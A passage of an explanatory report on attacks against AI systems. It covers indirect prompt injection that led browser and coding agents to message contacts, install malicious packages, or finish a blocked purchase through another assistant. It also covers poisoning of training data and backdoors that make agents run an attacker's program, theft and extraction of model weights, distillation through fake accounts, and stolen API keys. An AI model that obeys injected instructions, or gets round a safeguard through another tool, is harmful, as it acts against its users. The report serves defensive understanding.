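Untrusted text can still put a false address into an existing step, which is why CaMeL needs the rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It suits requests whose steps are clear in advance. It is less suited to a request like "do what the plumber's email asks", because the plan has to come from the email.

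A simpler defence is to ask the user to approve an agent's actions. ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威* reports that OpenAI added a warning before ChatGPT opens an unverified web address, and that the programming editor VS Code now asks before its agent fetches an unknown one. Approving 200 actions a day at ten seconds each would take a user about 33 minutes. Kaspersky notes that developers often turn these approval requests off.

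Attackers may get round the questions even when they stay on. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research showing that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which didn't check whether the click was real. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity showed how hidden text on a newsletter's sign-up page got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts (Gulf News, *WhatsApp warning*). In another experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying a tablet on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete the purchase, and the assistant did. Zenity had told OpenAI of its findings in January, and OpenAI has since strengthened Atlas's protections.

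The chip maker NVIDIA recommends that developers assume a prompt injection will succeed and run fully autonomous agents in isolation from important systems. In one of its examples, the coding assistant Cursor refused a command hidden in a bug report but installed a malicious package that came with a proposed code change. Isolation would have contained the damage, but it also prevents an agent from working on the systems its user cares about.

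Spending limits can help even when attackers get past them. Whoever wrote the fake library apparently kept the price low enough that no limit would block it. At $3 per agent, he would need more than 1,600 victims to collect the $5,000 that the attacker in Forcepoint's example takes from one.

### Whether better models resist better

Developers also add filters, which adaptive attacks have often defeated, and train models to ignore injected instructions. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and then stop working on. If training worked better on more capable models, the most capable agents might also be the hardest to hijack.

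*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded against every model. Their success rate was higher when they hid malicious instructions in outside data than when they typed them to the model directly.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran a contest devoted to indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The contest covered 41 situations, including email, programming and the use of web pages. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Every model failed sometimes, but some failed much more often than others:

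| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8 |

The last column is the smallest number of attempts n for which the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, is at least one half, where s is the success rate. The formula assumes independent attempts, which is only roughly true because people reuse whatever has worked. The contestants also had an advantage over real attackers, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

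Among the three Claude models, the most capable was also the most resistant, which supports the idea that capability helps. The comparison between companies does not support it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a set of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation. With so few models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance (p = 0.3), and it would have to be about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The UK AI Security Institute's figure for jailbreaks was also about 10%, but it also came from contest data, and the two datasets may overlap.

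A company's training methods seem to matter more. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and on some newer ones. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, Meta's SecAlign 70B was still among the open-weight models that generally did worse than the leading closed ones, even though it was trained specifically against injection.

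The replays also showed that an attacker gains more by starting with the most resistant model. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. One template, a message that the agent was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore reuse a good injection against many products, even when different companies built the models.

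The contest tested models from 2025, mostly without step-by-step reasoning. Later models still make mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash paid Zscaler's fake shop, and GPT-5.4 accepted a counterfeit cryptocurrency site as genuine when Zscaler gave it other web pages for comparison but not the real site. When the real site was included, none of the 26 models was fooled.

Better resistance also doesn't necessarily make an agent a worse target. An injection succeeds only if the agent follows the instruction and then manages to carry it out:

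s = P(follows) × P(completes, if it follows).

Suppose a weak agent follows 40% of injected instructions but completes only a tenth of those, because it gets lost on payment pages. Its s is 4%. A stronger agent that follows only 5% but completes nine in ten of those has an s of 4.5%. Google says one reason there have been few serious attacks so far is that older systems often couldn't reliably carry out a malicious action even after an attacker had taken control of them. The accuracy reading is therefore partly right for agents, because a hijacker needs an agent that works. People also give more access to agents that work well. If the stronger agent's user trusts it with $5,000 and the weaker agent's user allows only $50, an attacker gains an average of $225 per attempt on the stronger agent and $2 on the weaker one.

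## Training data taken from the public

Text that a model learns from can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas an injected email misleads one person's agent. An early and crude example was Tay, a chatbot imitating a young American woman that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, according to the BBC's *Tay*.

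eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it had both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Only the second part would count as poisoning, because a program that just repeats a sentence has learned nothing from it.

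The attackers had no obvious way to make money from this, and Stuff's *Microsoft* called them trolls. Tay was a poor imitation of a person, it controlled nothing, and nobody depended on it, but it had a famous owner and a public account. People who attack for amusement, unlike thieves, want others to see the result, so they choose visible systems, whether or not these work well. Sending Tay a message took almost no effort, so a little amusement was reason enough. Such attacks are also easy to discover, so they probably make up a larger share of reported incidents than of all incidents.

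### Getting into the training set

Tay learned from whoever spoke to it, so its attackers only had to send it messages. Most models learn from data that a developer has collected, and early research on poisoning simply assumed that the attacker could add to that data.

Gradient-based poisoning appears to date from 2012, a year before gradient-based evasion. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible gap on either side. The attacker adds one example x with a wrong label and looks for the x that maximises

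L(x) = the loss, on a separate set of examples, of the classifier trained on the original data plus x.

Unlike in an evasion attack, every change to x also changes the classifier, so the program adjusts x slightly to increase the classifier's error, retrains the classifier and repeats. Biggio and colleagues tried this on classifiers trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. In their examples, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

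That image made up about 1% of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply get pictures into collections of 400 million images because of how their owners distributed them. Reaching the same 1% share in a collection of that size would still take 4 million images, which sounds like far too many for an outsider to plant.

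LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, with a caption for each. Its publishers don't supply the images, partly because of storage costs and copyright. Developers download them from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a newer collection.

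Some attacks need to change only a tiny share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They chose only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000, and left the captions unchanged. The attack made the model give a chosen picture a specific wrong label 60% of the time.

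The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted the visitors. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied, each of which they could have poisoned. Then they looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, such as a domain that had changed both its owner and its images. They found one such domain in the dataset with the best records, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. The attack had been cheap and possible for years, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it, probably because making a model misclassify one picture wasn't worth $60 to most people.

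Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, though Wikipedia would probably have blocked anyone who tried it on that scale.

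### About 250 documents

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check. In October 2025 a group from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that, at least for a simple attack, a poisoner does not need to control a fixed share of that text. Researchers had usually assumed that a fixed share was necessary, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison.

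Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the others from half or twice that amount. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

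With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
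| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as thoroughly as the smallest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, the share researchers had often assumed, would have taken about 155,000.

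The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The trigger phrase also hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so training on more of that text probably does little to weaken the association. When the researchers poisoned the later training of a finished chatbot, the number of poisoned examples again decided whether the attack worked, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

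An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has no such advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Since Δ depends on the share, the damage from a fixed number of bad documents shrinks as the training set grows, if C and a stay the same.

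Writing gibberish after an odd phrase is also a mild harm. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a command line. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run a program the attacker had chosen. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. With this trigger, the largest agent,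 which had 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to plant in text the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and did their ordinary work as well as before, so normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

The poison consisted of about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text. When Hu and colleagues tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20% in a similar run with the full amount. These were single runs, and even the lower rate is alarming if thousands of people use the agent. But 2,500 is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker result, so the number required evidently depends on what the attacker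 wants to plant. The success rate also rose with model size. With the file path as the trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest agent and 92.7% in the largest. If this trend continues, a model of commercial size might need fewer documents, but nobody has published such a test.

### How much planted text reaches a model

Anyone can write 250 documents, but it is harder to get a developer to train on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on saved pages, without posting anything on real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the developer's filters for language and quality.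 The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. A program can skip the pages that have no comment section, which leaves about 6,300 comments to post. The simulation does not account for the possibility that real websites block automated comments.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments could make a model express an opinion, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. With 0.1% of its training text poisoned, their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary chatbot training shrank this gap from 19 points to less than 3. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that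 chatbot training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as those about cars, but contains nothing about the backdoor's trigger.

### The Pravda network

The clearest apparent attempt to poison language models outside the laboratory comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts their output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argued that the network may be meant to get chatbots to repeat its claims,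 a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this figure because NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish all of them, and included in its count some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. The paper's own test put 13 questions to four chatbots many times in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% repeated a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that reliable news outlets had not covered. The study concludes that chatbots cite these sites because they find no better sources, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

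The low percentages are reassuring for people who ask ordinary questions. But the explanation doesn't rule out grooming, because a propagandist would do best on subjects that nobody else has written about. Both tests also used chatbots that can search the web, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda page may have just found it in a search and never have trained on it. Developers can easily block the site from searches, but they may have to retrain a model to remove something it has learned.

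*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Many developers use this web archive for training. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly release of 2 billion pages, they would have made up only one page in 50,000, though their share of the pages on a narrow subject could be much higher.

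DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older propaganda articles to see whether the model would continue them word for word. The model reproduced an article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 saved pages. The model couldn't have learned many of a Chinese network's articles through Common Crawl, which doesn't run the script that loaded their text.

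Propaganda can get into a model, but a model may never learn a page that has been archived, and a finished chatbot may not repeat a remembered article as true. DFRLab cites the study of 250 documents as evidence that a few pages can compromise a model's answers, but the documents in that study taught models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The Pravda sites are meant to change what models say about the war in Ukraine, which is closer to Graf and colleagues' test with car brands, where most of the effect disappeared. But republishing other people's articles automatically costs very little, so a government could consider it worthwhile even if it rarely works.

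### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some people poison training data to protect their work. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists who don't want developers to train on their pictures without permission. It makes small changes to a picture, much like those in an adversarial example. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but to a model it might have the features of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures, all labelled as dogs, starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. *TextCloak* (2026) proposes a similar method for writers, who would alter their text before publishing it so that a model fine-tuned on it without permission learns little.

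These artists and writers want developers to leave their work alone or pay for it. An artist therefore succeeds if a developer detects the altered pictures and discards them, whereas a propagandist whose material was discarded would have failed. The artist loses only if the developer finds a way to undo the changes and trains on the pictures anyway. The developer has time to look for a way, because the artist has to publish first and can't alter copies that other people have already saved.

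An artist also gains little from their own use of the program. One artist's pictures are a tiny part of what a model learns about dogs, so most of the deterrent effect comes from other artists' use of it. An artist might still use it out of anger or principle rather than for profit.

### Filters, origins and snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against expired domains. Whoever compiles the list of addresses also publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers then discard every image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but the check can also discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which someone had probably just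 resized or saved again.

For Wikipedia, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggested saving articles in random order when taking a snapshot, or holding the snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. It estimated that volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would reduce the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth.

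Neither method helps with text that was already harmful when the collector arrived and that nobody is going to correct, like the Pravda articles. Developers have to filter this out, and the near-constant number makes a filter's job harder. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes a share r of the poison, the attacker has to supply

250 / (1 − r)

documents. A filter that catches 99% only raises the number to 25,000, which a program could write in a day. Hu and colleagues add that a filter may have little to look for. Their most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, and worked far better than imitation transcripts of an agent at work, which are easier to recognise.

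On the other hand, mistakes do a developer less harm here than in most of the earlier cases. A spam filter that blocks one real message may do serious harm, but a developer who wrongly discards 20 million of 2 billion web pages will hardly notice. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for a different reason, Goodfellow's point about the advantage of going second. That advantage helps only developers who inspect their data and the trained model.

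Filters can also use a page's source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to find recently added text. DFRLab recommends checking Common Crawl for known propaganda sites. That would remove the Pravda pages, but not other copies of the articles they republish.

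All these methods exclude some text from training, which is easiest for developers who have plenty of it. Graf and colleagues warn that the danger may be greater in languages with little text online, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the data. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they studied were easier to poison than the English one, and models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

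## Theft and copying of the models themselves

Poisoning changes a model that someone else will run, but other attackers want a model for their own use. The claim that weak AI wasn't worth attacking applies best to them, because nobody has a reason to steal a model that isn't worth running. They can copy the model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or run the original at another customer's expense.

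### What a thief gains

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

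Anyone can already rent most leading models for a few dollars, so a thief gains only what paying customers don't get. A stolen copy runs without the developer's classifiers, nobody monitors its use, and the developer can't switch it off, advantages that a spy agency might value highly.

RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers passed on the other model, so neither leak required a break-in at a data centre.

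The public record is a poor guide to theft by governments. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. RAND then sorted attacks into five groups by the resources behind them, and described a security level (SL) meant to stop each group:

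| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Weights kept on servers only, never on employees' computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets them use the weights but not copy them |
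| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software won't protect the weights if an engineer has left a copy on a poorly protected machine.

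States can spread the cost of an attack method over many operations, an advantage that price lists don't show. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence agency, like the refund fraudster, pays once and can use the method repeatedly.

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. A leading model takes up terabytes, while a token of text takes about four bytes. Suppose a group of machines holds 2 terabytes of weights and produces a billion tokens, or 4 gigabytes, a day. If the hardware lets only 8 gigabytes a day leave, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 500 days to copy the weights. But a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights, so the limit has to apply to small groups of machines and not just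 to the company as a whole.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that would reach it. Laboratories do not state their security levels publicly, so their progress is difficult to judge. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate. Anthropic did announce in May 2025 that it had adopted stricter protections for its weights, including limits on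 outgoing data. It did not claim that these would stop the best-equipped states, so it was aiming no higher than SL3.

### Solving for the weights

An outsider can sometimes work out a model's weights without breaking in anywhere. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed how to do this with simple models that companies offered as online services. A logistic regression model with two inputs, for example, returns a probability p that satisfies

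log (p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The attacker chooses x₁ and x₂ and sees p, so each query gives one equation for the three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b. Three queries are enough:

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | log (p / (1 − p)) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | +1 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

A model of this kind that reads MNIST digits has 784 weights and one constant for each digit. If the service returned exact probabilities, 785 well-chosen queries would be enough to copy the model exactly. Papernot and colleagues sent about that many queries to Amazon's classifier, but they used only the labels it returned, so their copy was only approximate.

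Language models have billions of weights and many non-linear steps, so their equations are far too hard to solve this way. But the last step is linear, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used it to recover part of several commercial models.

To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, g. It then multiplies g by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

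logits = W × g.

The width h is usually a few thousand, while l may be 32,000 or 100,000. If the width were only two, every answer would still be a list of l logits, but each list would be a mixture of the same two columns of W. An attacker who had two answers that were not multiples of each other could build any later answer by mixing them. With a width of h, the attacker needs h such answers. To find h, the attacker sends more than h random prompts, collects the logits in a table, and computes the table's rank, which is the smallest number of answers from which all the others can be mixed.

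In practice, rounding errors make every answer look slightly new. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each extra dimension contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation gives W, though multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bias to any token to make it more or less likely. A large bias B pushes token i into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with a reference token R:

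zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where z is a token's logit and y is the log probability that the service returns. Each query measures four tokens in this way. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million queries.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the width of its older model babbage for $2 and recovered the whole final layer for $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths. They estimated that recovering the full final layers of these versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

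The attack was cheap, but a thief could do little with the result. In LLaMA 65B, the final layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for such a layer and no obvious way to extract the one beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since shown that a model's outputs can reveal a narrow point one layer further down, but this measures the model's shape without copying its weights. Despite the attack's limited use, OpenAI and Google changed their services. One defence the researchers had suggested was to forbid queries that both use a bias and return log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

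### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

A competitor doesn't need the original weights if it can train its own model to give similar answers. In distillation, a "student" model learns to predict a stronger model's answers token by token, as it would learn from any other text. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid customers to distil their models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is especially valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

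In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these. In June the company told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

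By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the later figures for four of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
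| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | not accused | 3.4 million (June to July) |

Some of these exchanges began with the laboratories' own customers. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Moonshot could then train on both the questions and the answers. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the traffic that laboratories forwarded.

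The laboratories targeted the best model they could copy from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because the model's defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic tries to keep Claude's reasoning from distillers, who have looked for ways to extract it. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that told Claude to write its reasoning inside text tags before answering. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked. Graham-Cumming had searched for his spam filter's weak words in much the same way, with 10,000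 copies of one message.

Distillation on this scale is hard to hide. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds. But detecting the accounts doesn't end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Laboratories buy access from resellers, known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

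Even at a hypothetical ten cents each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million, a small fraction of what Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra. The student model still has to be trained, so distillation avoids only part of that expense.

### How much the copying explains

Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that the laboratories collected its models' answers. The company matched technical details of the requests to particular laboratories and, in DeepSeek's case, traced accounts to individual researchers. Its evidence of how much the laboratories gained is weaker. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvement "substantial" but could not put a number on it, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that the gain was large, because the company supports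 American limits on chip exports to China. DeepSeek's success with few chips had made those limits look ineffective, and Anthropic argues that much of this progress came from American models.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six firms and concludes from the size and sophistication of their campaigns that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. But the number of requests shows how hard a company tried, not how much of its model's ability came from distillation. Some of the dates are also wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had already released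 R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Liu reported that DeepSeek also had not publicly answered a similar accusation that OpenAI made to Congress that month.

Fortune (2026) raised the question of where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. The false identities and stolen cards are plainly fraud, but companies that trained their models on other people's writing will find it harder to condemn learning from someone else's output without permission. In 2025 Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

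At least one large Chinese company, ByteDance, apparently decided against distilling its rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that founder Zhang Yiming barred researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance was not among the seven laboratories that Anthropic accused. It had much the same opportunity as the others, so a valuable target and a cheap method don't guarantee an attack.

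In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. By August the government was threatening sanctions. The agencies' September advisory recommends that companies share information about suspicious accounts and look for signs such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.

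It also suggests subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that they are less useful for training. This would be hard to do fairly, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and couldn't tell why. Anthropic had already apologised for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which worked similarly.

### Stolen keys

Some attackers want free use of a model rather than its weights or an imitation. A program identifies itself to a service such as Claude with an API key, a kind of long password, and the service bills the key's owner. Anthropic describes criminals, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole API keys while breaking into companies and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One member also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in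 the code.

A stolen key makes an attack cheaper, because the key's owner pays for the computing. It also helps hide the attacker, whose requests appear to come from the owner. As models become better at hacking, the key becomes more valuable to criminals, even if its owner uses it only to summarise documents.

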